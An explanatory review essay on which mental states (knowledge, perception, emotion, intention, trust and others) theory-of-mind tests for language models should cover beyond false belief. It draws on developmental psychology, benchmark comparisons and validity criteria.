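# Which mental states theory-of-mind tests for AI should cover beyond beliefs and desires

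## What theory-of-mind tests measure and why they began with belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to other people and to oneself, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, someone who sees a man patting his pockets in front of a locked door might use it to conclude that he wants to get in and thinks he has lost his keys. Psychologists have tested it in young children since the early 1980s. In the late 2010s computer scientists began to adapt those tests for AI systems, and they now apply them mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the tests concern belief, especially false belief. Whether they should also cover knowledge, perception, emotion, intention, trust and other states matters to anyone who reads the scores, because a system could track people's beliefs perfectly and still misjudge what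 they feel or whom they rely on.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee has one. They called a system of inferences about mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of his reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge of how to get them.

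The first experiment on theory of mind was about purpose at least as much as belief. Premack and Woodruff thought purpose or intention is the state people attribute most widely, followed closely by belief, knowledge, guessing, doubt and pretence. They mentioned trust as an important state missing from their list but did not pursue it.

### The false-belief task

In experiments where one individual predicts what another will do, the prediction can be right even if the predictor gives no thought to the other's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper noticed this problem, and Bloom and German (2000) retell the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket and a hungry person walks in. An observer can correctly predict that the person will look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there.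 To rule this out, the tester needs a case in which what the person believes differs from what is true.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a case for children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later, and their version became the standard one:

1. Sally, a doll, puts her marble in a basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, a second doll, Anne, takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box.
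3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble.

The right answer is the basket. The child has watched the whole scene and knows that the marble is in the box, so a child who answers from the state of the world, or from her own knowledge of it, will say "the box". Only a child who works from what Sally believes has a reason to say "the basket". When a belief is true, all of these routes lead to the same answer and the tester cannot tell which one the child took. That is why researchers came to regard a false belief as the cleanest test. (A child who guesses between two containers still has an even chance.)

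Most children pass between the ages of three and five. In a common variant, the child opens a familiar sweet tube, finds a pencil inside, and has to say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Harder versions test second-order beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Children start to pass these at about five or six.

Bloom and German argued that the Sally-Anne task should not be treated as the test of theory of mind, because it also requires other abilities. The child has to follow a story with two characters, remember both where the marble was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. That task involves no false beliefs, so their difficulty with the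 Sally-Anne task may have little to do with belief.

The task also misses much of what small children can do. Bloom and German describe an experiment in which two-year-olds wanted a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to its place more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there, which suggests that they keep some track of what the parent knows. On this view, passing the task is informative, but failing it may not be. That seems right for children, but the case is less simple for language models.

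### Belief, desire and intention

A false belief alone doesn't predict what someone will do. Sally goes to the basket because she thinks the marble is there and wants it. The belief–desire–intention model of action, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s, adds intention as a step between wanting and doing. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) defines a belief as an informational state, something the person judges to be true; a desire as a motivational state, which need not involve any commitment; and an intention as a choice with commitment, usually to a concrete action towards a goal. Sally may want both the marble and her lunch. Once she decides to fetch the marble, she has an intention, and her belief about the basket determines where she goes to carry it out.

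Using the model to predict an action from mental states is fairly easy, but inferring the mental states from an action is harder because different combinations can produce the same behaviour. If Sally walks straight to the box, she may have learned of the switch, or she may want something else that she keeps there. The false-belief task avoids this problem by making her desire obvious, so only her belief has to be inferred.

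Some AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to compare AI systems, take the mental states they test directly from this model. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, NegotiationToM, whose questions concern the desires, beliefs and intentions of two people bargaining with each other. But the model has no separate category for how a belief came about, what a person feels, or how one person relates to another.

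### The borrowed car

A small story shows what else a tester could ask about. Nadia lends Omar her car until six. At five he scratches it. He parks it in a side street and does not tell her. Each of these questions concerns a different kind of state:

- **Belief:** What condition does Nadia think her car is in at six?
- **Desire:** What does Nadia want Omar to do by six?
- **Intention:** What is Omar trying to achieve by parking in the side street?
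- **Knowledge:** Does Nadia know that the car has a scratch?
- **Percept:** Can Nadia see the scratch from where she is standing?
- **Emotion:** How does Omar feel as he hands back the keys?
- **Implied meaning:** Nadia finds the scratch and writes to Omar, "Thanks for taking such good care of it." What does she mean?
- **Trust:** Now that she has found the scratch, would Nadia rely on Omar to look after something else of hers?
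- **Nested state:** What does Omar think Nadia believes about the car?
- **Personality:** Is Omar someone who generally avoids awkward conversations?

Personality is a trait, not a state, but it affects how an observer interprets the other states. The belief question has the same structure as the Sally–Anne task, with a scratch in place of a moved marble. Nadia thinks the car is as she left it, but the reader knows it is scratched. The knowledge question has an equally firm answer, but the intention question does not, because the story is compatible with Omar choosing the side street to hide the damage or because it had the only free space. A reader can't answer the percept question without knowing where Nadia is and which side of the car faces her.

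### A list drawn from children's tests

AI researchers who want a list of mental states that goes beyond belief usually turn to one from developmental psychology. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) searched work from 1983 to 2019 for theory-of-mind tests used with children under six. They found 220 distinct measures in 830 studies and sorted them by what they tested into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as irony, lies and jokes. They divided these categories into 39 finer abilities and named the scheme Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS.

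Beliefs figured in 75.5% of the studies, but emotions in only 23.9%, desires in 21.4%, knowledge in 19.6% and percepts in 11.7%. Intentions, which Premack and Woodruff had put first, figured in 4.3%, and non-literal communication in 3.6%. (A study could count in more than one category.) The dominance of belief looks more like a habit than a shortage of other tests, since only 49 of the 220 measures concern belief. Psychologists kept reusing the same few measures. The change-of-location task with Sally and Anne appeared in 396 articles and the unexpected-contents task in 414, each close to half of the total.

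ATOMS has limits as a checklist for machines. Beaudoin and colleagues built it mainly to organise their data, and they complain that the field lacks a detailed theory of what theory of mind consists of. The list includes a state if someone had made a test of it for young children. Beaudoin and colleagues also excluded measures of empathy, of recognising emotion from faces and voices, of moral reasoning and of cooperation, because they considered these separate abilities or ones that build on theory of mind. The exclusions were a sensible way to keep the review manageable, but the review was unlikely to include states that appear mainly in dealings between adults.

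The categories also overlap. In one task, Ella the elephant is about to open a can of her favourite drink, but somebody has secretly replaced the contents with a drink she dislikes. The child has to say how Ella feels before she tastes it. Answering requires an understanding of desire, belief and emotion together, but Beaudoin and colleagues put the task under beliefs because each measure could go in only one category. The seventh category, non-literal communication, is a skill that draws on several mental states rather than a mental state itself.

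Trust is not on the list because the list reflects what developmental psychologists had tested in children under six. Its absence does not determine whether a test for AI should include it.

### How far AI benchmarks have widened

Ma and colleagues brought ATOMS into AI research, partly because tests for small children have simple, comparable set-ups that are easy to put to a language model. When they sorted 21 existing benchmarks by its categories, belief and intention dominated. The prominence of intention is surprising given its 4.3% share in the child studies. It arises partly because several of the benchmarks come from work in which a system watches a figure move through a simulated world and infers its goal. Ma and colleagues caution that many benchmarks mix several states without stating clearly which one a question targets. They also note that language technology researchers had long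 studied emotion and irony without calling it theory of mind, so a count of theory-of-mind benchmarks understates how much work exists.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to cover the list in one benchmark, *ToMBench*. They started with eight established psychological tasks, which covered only 19 of the abilities they wanted to test, and wrote extra questions for another 12. The benchmark has 2,860 multiple-choice questions on these 31 abilities, which fall into six of the seven categories. They left out percepts because they thought those tests need pictures. Belief is still the largest category with 882 questions, followed by non-literal communication (748), emotion (420), intention (340), knowledge (290) and desire (180).

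Each ToMBench item has a short everyday story, a question and up to four options. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The first question is what Mike probably feels. The second is why he would feel guilty instead of proud. One option is that he made a serious mistake and fears others will find out; another is that his brother exhausts himself working to pay for the lessons. Both would make many people feel guilty, which shows how hard it is to write wrong options for questions that go beyond where a character believes an object is.

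Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote all the stories themselves so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. GPT-4, the best model of the time, averaged 75.3% across the abilities, compared with 86.1% for twenty graduate students. But it scored higher than the students on the false-belief task. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the task has many published examples and its stories follow a fixed template. If they are right, Bloom and German's rule that passing is informative holds less well for a language model than for a two-year-old, who has not seen those examples.

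The table below shows which states fourteen benchmarks cover. The third column follows a comparison in *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) that has no entry for percepts or non-literal communication. The last column adds states that appear in the ToMBench paper, the two reviews already mentioned, or *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025).

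| Benchmark | Material | States in the 2026 comparison | Added from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (2019) | template stories | belief | – |
| MindCraft (2021) | dialogue during a joint task | belief, intention, knowledge | percepts |
| CPA (2023) | dialogue during a joint task | belief, intention, knowledge | percepts |
| FANToM (2023) | model-written conversations | belief | knowledge |
| Hi-ToM (2023) | template stories | belief | – |
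| BigToM (2023) | template stories | belief | desire, percepts |
| Common-ToM (2024) | spoken dialogue | belief | – |
| OpenToM (2024) | model-written stories | belief | emotion |
| ToMBench (2024) | human-written stories | belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge | non-literal communication |
| DynToM (2025) | model-written scenarios | belief, intention, emotion | – |
| ToMATO (2025) | conversations between models | belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge | – |
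| SimpleToM (2026) | short stories by models and people | belief | – |
| RecToM (2026) | recommendation dialogue | belief, desire, intention | – |
| DialToM (2026) | counselling and persuasion dialogue | belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge, trust | – |

Every row includes belief. Yadav and colleagues list seven of the fourteen benchmarks as covering only belief, which is somewhat harsh. OpenToM, for example, also has questions on emotion, and Sarıtaş and colleagues list FANToM as covering knowledge. The last column also needs some care, because a benchmark can include a state without scoring it. BigToM's stories mostly supply the percepts, such as what a character saw, and the model has to work out what the character believes or will do.

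A larger pool of questions from late 2026 is distributed across mental states in much the same way. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, assembled 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks and grouped them by state, using categories adapted from ATOMS. Eight of the nine benchmarks supplied questions on belief, but only two supplied questions on irony, hints and similar social meaning. They left the percept questions from one benchmark, CogToM, ungrouped until they could map them more finely, and they had no group for trust. Researchers can now choose among several benchmarks for emotion, desire, intention or knowledge, but DialToM is the only benchmark in either collection that tests trust.

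## What qualifies a mental state for a place in a test

Theory of mind covers mental states in general, and someone who is good at working out one kind of state may be poor at working out another. So a test limited to beliefs can only support a claim about how well an AI works out beliefs.

Few researchers dispute the first step. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, brought together 45 researchers from fields including neuroscience and philosophy to agree on definitions. Ninety per cent of them accepted a definition of the ability that covers mental states in general, with knowledge, intentions, emotions and perception as the examples. Belief was not even among the examples. (The panel prefers to call this ability "mentalizing" and to keep "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, but two-thirds of its members already used the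 terms as synonyms.)

The third step follows from the second, but researchers don't always respect it. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises a well-known paper by Michal Kosinski, which suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Kosinski's evidence was that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old would. That result doesn't show whether GPT-4 can tell that a friend is embarrassed or that a remark is a hint.

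The second step is an empirical claim that could be wrong. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) explains why skill with different states might go together. Even the Sally-Anne story involves more than Sally's belief and desire. Her belief comes from what she saw earlier, and she will be surprised when she finds the basket empty. Someone who understands how these states connect could probably answer a question about any of them. In that case, a belief test would be a reasonable sample of the whole ability.

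### When a test needs no mind-reading

Including every state that fits the definition can put different abilities under one label. Quesque and colleagues complain that researchers use the same label for attributing beliefs and for sorting faces by emotion. The best-known example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which shows a photograph of the area around someone's eyes and offers four words, such as "pensive", "irritated", "excited" and "hostile". A test-taker who has learned which expressions go with which words can choose correctly without any idea of what the person in the photograph is thinking about or why. Wang and colleagues conclude that the test measures emotion recognition and not theory of mind.

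This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and found that most do not require people to represent someone else's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state at all. They proposed two criteria for a valid task, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, also use in discussing tests of language models:

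- **Non-merging:** The test-taker must attribute a state that differs from their own.
- **Mentalizing:** A simpler process than mind-reading cannot explain success.

In the story of the borrowed car, asking what condition Nadia thinks her car is in meets the first criterion, because the reader knows about the scratch and she does not. Asking how Omar feels as he hands back the keys meets it less well. Most readers would feel guilty in his place, so they can answer correctly by reporting how they would feel. A language model might choose "guilty" just because that word often appears in stories about damaging a friend's property.

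A better question is how Nadia feels at six. She is pleased to have her car back on time, though the reader knows she has a reason to be annoyed. But a model may answer "pleased" only because that is the usual word for someone whose car comes back on time. The tester can check for this with a second version in which Nadia notices the scratch. A model that still answers "pleased" was not basing its answer on what she knows.

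Quesque and Rossetti's two criteria apply to tasks, so they don't favour belief over other states. The review *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* rates individual tests against both. The tests that pass include the Hinting Task, in which people work out what a speaker wants from an indirect remark; the Faux Pas Test, in which they have to notice a social blunder; and some tests built on films of social encounters. A broad test can therefore meet both criteria if its designers write each item carefully enough.

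A belief item that is valid for children can also fail the second criterion when a machine takes the test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks into a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, that counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Its passing would show neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for children.

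Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while most of the negative evidence comes from models failing on altered stories that would not trouble a person. Those failures suggest that the models were using some other method. They warn that failures can mislead too, since a deliberately tricky story may require general reasoning that has little to do with other minds.

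The simpler processes open to a language model include anything it might have picked up from an enormous amount of text, so a tester can rarely be sure of having excluded them all. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tackled this by stating the simpler processes precisely and checking whether they explained the results. People and language models played 150 rounds of a game in the role of an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer chooses whether to inspect. Sohail and colleagues then compared four explanations of each player's choices:

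1. The player follows a fixed random mix of working and shirking.
2. The player repeats whatever has paid off, without considering the employer.
3. The player predicts the employer's next move from past moves.
4. The player also anticipates how their own choices will change what the employer expects.

The fourth explanation fitted the human players best. Sohail and colleagues also found signs of mentalizing in the language models, though these varied a lot with the model's company and size. GPT-5 earned about as many points as people. GPT-4.1 earned far fewer, but caught up when the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. This is stronger evidence of mentalizing than a correct answer to a story question. The method works because a tester can write each rival strategy in a two-choice game as a formula, which would be much harder for a question about embarrassment.

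### Three practical questions

A state can support valid items and still not be worth the space. Three further questions help in choosing between states.

The first criterion is whether knowing the state improves predictions of someone's behaviour when we already know their beliefs and desires. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) gives prediction as one of the main reasons for wanting theory of mind in a machine.

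Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 borrowers are in Omar's position. They all believe that the owner hasn't noticed the scratch, and they all want to be honest and to avoid a row. Forty have decided to confess that evening, and 36 of them do. Of the 60 who have not decided to, six confess anyway, which brings the total to 42. Half of the 100 borrowers feel guilty, and 21 people confess in each half.

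| What a forecaster knows about each borrower | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | 58 |
| Beliefs, desires and whether he feels guilty | 58 |
| Beliefs, desires and whether he has decided to confess | 90 |

If the forecaster knows only the borrowers' beliefs and desires, he has to make the same prediction for every borrower, and the best one is "he won't confess". Knowing who feels guilty doesn't help, because those borrowers confess no more often than the others. Knowing who intends to confess helps a great deal. The forecaster predicts that the 40 who have decided to confess will do so and is right about 36 of them, and he predicts that the other 60 will stay silent and is right about 54.

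One objection is that the 40 who decided to confess may have wanted to be honest more than the others did. If the forecaster had known how strong each desire was, also knowing the intention might have helped much less. So the answer to the first question depends on how precisely one describes the beliefs and desires. The same problem arises with trust, which some would reduce to a belief about how someone will behave.

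A test shouldn't exclude percepts just because they add little to a prediction once the person's beliefs are known. If a forecaster knows that Nadia believes her car is scratched, it hardly matters whether she saw the scratch or heard about it. In real life, though, the forecaster has to work out her beliefs, and knowing what she could see is often the best way to do that.

The second question is whether people agree on the right answer. The best evidence comes from *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 8,513 items in 46 tasks, mostly adapted from psychology. Each item has a short scene, a question and four options. For most tasks, the researchers wrote a few examples and GPT-5.1 generated many more. Two trained graduate students, from a group of 42, then answered each question independently, and another reviewer corrected or discarded items with problems. The table shows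 the tasks on which the two students agreed most and least often before those corrections.

| Category | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | feelings after doing something wrong, 100% | how one event affects two people, 80% |
| Desire | having several desires, 100% | appearance and reality, 93% |
| Intention | persuasion, 100% | predicting an action, 77% |
| Knowledge | attention to unfamiliar things, 100% | errors from relying on one sense, 71% |
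| Belief | double bluff, 100% | beliefs about beliefs, 72% |
| Non-literal communication | sarcasm, 99% | humour, 83% |

The students' agreement varied more within the belief questions and within the emotion questions than between the two categories. They agreed on every question about how people feel after doing something wrong, but on only 72% of the questions about beliefs about beliefs. This suggests that agreement depends more on how a tester writes an item than on which mental state it concerns. However, the students were all studying philosophy or AI and chose from only four options. A more varied group answering in its own words would probably agree less, especially about emotions.

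Low agreement can also mean that a story has no single right answer, as with Omar's reason for choosing the side street. A tester who marks one reason as correct will penalise a model for giving another. The tester could add a detail that establishes the reason, or accept "the story does not say" as an answer.

Third, a designer should ask whether the state matters in real interaction. Wang and colleagues report that 17 of the 23 classic measures reviewed by Quesque and Rossetti make the test-taker an onlooker. AI benchmarks have inherited this design. Of the 21 that Ma and colleagues surveyed, 12 made the model a passive observer and only three made it an active participant. Wang and colleagues would rather start with users and what they need from language models.

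Judging mental states by whether an assistant needs to understand them changes which ones look important. The ATOMS list includes the understanding that a child who has never heard of something cannot pretend to be it. Testers can write clear items about that, but few adults need an assistant to know it. Someone who asks for help with a message to Omar, however, needs the assistant to recognise that Nadia is hurt and may not rely on him again. Trust therefore has a stronger claim to a place in a test than its absence from tests for small children suggests. A model could recognise that Nadia is hurt and still write an unsuitable message, so a test of real interaction must also examine how the model acts on its answer.

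### Do skills with different states come apart?

The argument for testing a broad range of mental states assumes that skill at reasoning about one doesn't guarantee skill at reasoning about another. In adults, scores on different theory-of-mind tests are only weakly related. Montgomery and colleagues gave five measures to 207 American students with an average age of 19. The strongest correlation, 0.27, was between a test of complicated false beliefs and the Strange Stories test, in which people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) All the other correlations were below 0.2. They also describe an earlier study by Warnell and Redcay that found correlations between tests ranging from −0.115 to 0.125.

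Quesque and Rossetti's analysis predicts part of this pattern. By their criteria, the false-belief and Strange Stories tests require people to represent another perspective, but the eyes test does not. In the students' results, the eyes test was almost unrelated to the other two, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports a similar average correlation, 0.089, between the eyes test and Strange Stories across 27 samples. Quesque and Rossetti also think that a test in which people describe the movements of animated triangles needs only simple visual processing, but contrary to their prediction, it grouped statistically with the false-belief and Strange Stories tests.

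Weak correlations don't prove that the abilities are separate, because unreliable tests correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. The tests in this study were not very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ten-item eyes test scored 0.31, Strange Stories 0.48 and the false-belief test 0.69. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

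0.27 ÷ √(0.48 × 0.69) ≈ 0.47

So the skills behind the false-belief and Strange Stories tests may be moderately related. The same correction raises the correlation between the eyes test and Strange Stories only from 0.08 to about 0.21. These rough estimates suggest that noise explains only part of the gap. Either way, a person's belief score is a poor guide to their score on the other tests, so a belief test alone can't support broad claims.

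In *Development and validation of the newly developed Preschool Theory of Mind Assessment*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 205 Taiwanese children aged three to six a set of comic strips with eight scored items. Three items concerned what a character thinks or wants (the cognitive dimension) and five what a character feels (the affective dimension). Seven of the eight fitted a statistical model with these two dimensions, which at first seems to support a division between thoughts and feelings.

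| What the item is about | Children passing, cognitive | Children passing, affective |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a happy face | – | 95.8% |
| Recognising a sad face | – | 93.9% |
| Someone with different desires | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| An object moved unseen | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| A belief about a belief | 13.0% | 2.3% |

(The percentages appear to be based on all 215 children recruited, including ten whom Fu and colleagues later excluded.)

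The good fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Fu and colleagues did not report whether a one-dimensional model would have fitted just as well, or how closely the two dimensions were related. In two of the five affective items, children label a face, a kind of task Quesque and Rossetti would exclude. These two are also by far the easiest items, so a child's affective score depends partly on a skill that may not be theory of mind.

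The paired items are more informative because they keep the type of situation the same and change only the mental state. In all three pairs, fewer children passed the affective item. Fu and colleagues say this is because working out a feeling usually requires working out a thought or desire first. If they are right, a child who can say how a character with a false belief feels must understand the belief, but may understand the belief and still get the feeling wrong. The evidence is thin for the moved-object pair, where the pass rates differ by just 2.3 percentage points.

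In CogToM, the widest comparison of language models, Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. Overall accuracy rose from about 45–55% for the Llama 2 models to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Scores for emotion, desire and non-literal communication mostly fell between 80% and 95%, while scores for belief and knowledge varied widely between models. The median for percepts was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that models chose particular wrong answers more often than random guessing would.

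It is tempting to conclude that language models understand feelings and cannot take another person's point of view. But there are several reasons for caution:

- **Number of tasks:** The percept score comes from only two tasks, while emotion has nine.
- **Familiarity:** Tong and colleagues list 18 of their tasks as new to AI benchmarks. Both percept tasks are on that list and none of the emotion tasks are. Across the whole benchmark, models scored far higher on the familiar tasks, where average accuracy clustered around 90–100%.
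- **Who wrote the items:** GPT-5.1 generated most of the items but could not produce usable ones for one of the percept tasks. The easier categories may consist largely of questions that suit a language model.
- **No room to reason:** The prompt told models to answer without reasoning in writing. De Haan and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering cope better with changes to theory-of-mind tasks, so this rule may have lowered some scores.

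Differences within a category also make its average hard to interpret. In Tong and colleagues' tests of desire, models averaged about 95% on a task about having several desires at once, but about 60% on one about a person whose tastes differ from someone else's. If the tests had included only the second task, desire would have looked like a weakness.

Uneven scores could reflect separate abilities or just questions of unequal difficulty. A maths test with easy addition and hard multiplication would produce uneven scores even if both relied on one general ability. Every model did badly on percepts, which fits the explanation of unequal difficulty. Better evidence of separate abilities would be a crossover, in which one model beats another on emotion but loses to it on percepts. Crossovers are hard to find because most models score close to the maximum on emotion.

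CogToM shows that different tasks are difficult for models and for children. Tong and colleagues arranged six tasks in the order in which children usually master them. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%, so it did best on what children learn last. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on patterns in language instead of an understanding built on perception. That is plausible, but the reversed order would also appear if the early tasks lost more when the researchers turned physical situations into text.

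A fairer comparison would ask about several states in the same story and keep everything else as similar as possible. A tester could ask what Nadia can see, what she believes and how she feels, using equally long questions and equally tempting wrong options. The tester would then change one fact, such as which side of the car faces her, and check whether each answer changes as it should. If some models consistently got the change in her beliefs right but not the change in her feelings, and others did the opposite, unequal difficulty between the questions could not explain the results.

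## Knowledge and ignorance

Knowledge is the state closest to belief, except that a person can only know something that is true. If Nadia thinks her car is undamaged, she may be wrong, but if Omar knows that he scratched it, then he did scratch it. Linguists call verbs such as "know", "see" and "realise" factive, because a speaker who uses one takes what follows to be true. "Think", "guess" and "imagine" are non-factive.

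Whether someone knows something therefore depends on the world as well as on their mind. When Omar scratches the car at five, nothing changes in Nadia's mind, but from then on she cannot know that the car is undamaged, however sure she is.

*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter et al., 2021) lists three features of knowledge besides factivity. Knowledge is more than true belief. It isn't tied to one sense, so Nadia could learn of the scratch by seeing it, running a finger along the door or hearing about it from a neighbour. And an observer can recognise that someone else knows a thing without knowing it himself. A reader of the story can tell that Omar knows why he chose the side street without knowing the reason. Belief doesn't work like this, and the grammar reflects the difference, since we say that Omar knows why he parked there but never that he "believes why".

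### True belief and ignorance

The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a true belief and good reasons for it without having knowledge. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a man who believes he has a house key in his pocket. The key he is thinking of has fallen out, but a spare he forgot about is in his other pocket. His belief is true by coincidence, and most people would not call it knowledge.

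The same thing could happen to Nadia. Suppose she glances at the car and mistakes a streak of dried mud on the near door for a scratch. She now believes correctly that her car has a scratch, but the real scratch is on the far door. She will complain to Omar about the wrong door and change her mind when the mud washes off.

Not knowing also takes several forms. Nadia may be convinced that the car has no scratch, which is a false belief. She may also have no view, because she has not looked at the car or thought about its paintwork. The table shows how a friend's question, "Is there any damage?", would separate cases that a question about knowledge would not distinguish.

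| Nadia's state | Does she know that the car has a scratch? | Her likely reply to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| She is convinced that it has none | No | "None at all" |
| She has not thought about it | No | "I haven't looked" |
| She suspects one because Omar seemed nervous | No | "Possibly" |
| She has mistaken mud for a scratch | No, on most people's view | "Yes, on the near door" |
| She has seen the scratch | Yes | "Yes, on the far door" |

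A question about knowledge gets the same answer in the first four rows, so it can't distinguish them. A false-belief question that offers only "scratched" and "not scratched" as options has no correct answer for someone with no view. The story never says that Nadia assumes the car will come back as it left, though most people who lend out a car probably do. A tester who wants her to have a false belief should make that clear, for example by having her tell a friend that the car came back without a mark.

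### The argument that knowledge comes first

Phillips and colleagues argue, based on the evidence, that recognising knowledge is a simpler ability than recognising belief and does not depend on it. A common view in philosophy is that people work out what someone knows by first working out what they believe and then checking whether the belief is true and well founded. If that view is right, a test of beliefs already covers most of what a test of knowledge would.

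Part of their evidence comes from other primates. In a 2008 experiment by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, chimpanzees competed with a rival for hidden food. They went for the better food more often when the rival hadn't seen what happened to it than when the rival had. If the rival hadn't seen, it made no difference whether the food had been moved, which left the rival with a false belief about its location, or had been taken out of its container and put straight back. The chimpanzees distinguished a rival who knew where the food was from one who didn't, but not an ignorant rival from one with a false belief.

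Another experiment tested whether apes can recognise that someone knows more than they do. Chimpanzees and bonobos could see that a human competitor was watching food go into one of two containers, but could not see which one. The containers then swapped places while both the ape and the competitor watched. When the competitor reached for a container, the apes tended to choose that one. If the swap happened while the competitor wasn't looking, the apes should have chosen the other container. Five-year-old children worked this out, but the apes did not.

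Monkeys show a similar pattern. Rhesus monkeys looked longer, a sign of surprise, when a person who had seen where an object went reached into the wrong box. When the person had missed the object's last move, the monkeys looked equally long whichever box she reached into. The evidence on apes is less clear, because three sets of studies suggest that they can track false beliefs. Phillips and colleagues accept this as initial evidence but note that researchers still dispute what it means.

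Children understand knowledge before belief. They use the word "know" before "think", and they can usually say whether someone knows what is in a closed box at about three, roughly a year before they pass false-belief tasks. They also have trouble with true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. In one study, Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is out, his sister takes it, eats some, considers putting it in the green cupboard, and then returns it to the red one. Children aged four to six often failed to predict that Maxi would look in the red cupboard, although he had left the chocolate there and it was there again. They did not have this difficulty when Maxi knew where it was.

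The most direct evidence from adults comes from response times. Participants read short stories and judged as fast as they could whether a character "knows" or "thinks" something. They were faster with "knows", whether the right answer was yes or no. French speakers showed the same pattern, even though the French verb for "think" is more common than the one for "know". If people had to work out a belief before they could attribute knowledge, the belief judgements should have been faster.

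Another study tested whether people ever attribute knowledge without belief. In its scenario, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but is not confident that she remembers when Queen Elizabeth died. She decides to "just guess" and writes the correct year, 1603. Most participants agreed that Kate knew the date, but only a small minority agreed that she believed it.

Phillips and colleagues think the ability to recognize what others know developed for learning from them rather than predicting their behavior. Someone who can't see which of two boxes holds a ball gains little by predicting where another person will reach, but can learn a lot by noticing that the other person knows where it is. Phillips and Norby (2021) argue in *Factive Theory of Mind* that any difference in what a test-taker and another person know separates their views of the world, just as a false belief does. A question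 about knowledge can therefore test theory of mind without involving a false belief.

### Replies to the argument

The article by Phillips and colleagues was published with 36 commentaries. In *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, Westra accepts that people recognise knowledge faster than true belief but says that Phillips and colleagues do not explain why.

In *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, Rakoczy and Proft (2022) argue that only a basic form of knowledge attribution comes before belief attribution. This form tracks what someone has witnessed but not how they think of it. If Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house, she knows that Clark Kent is inside, but she knows that Superman is inside only if she also knows that they are the same man.

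Children begin to understand such cases at about four, when they also begin to pass false-belief tasks, and performance on the two kinds of task is strongly related. Rakoczy and Proft conclude that full knowledge attribution develops together with belief attribution. Their account predicts that adults will lose their speed advantage for "knows" when the answer depends on how a person thinks of something. If they do, the speed experiments would support a narrower claim than Phillips and colleagues make.

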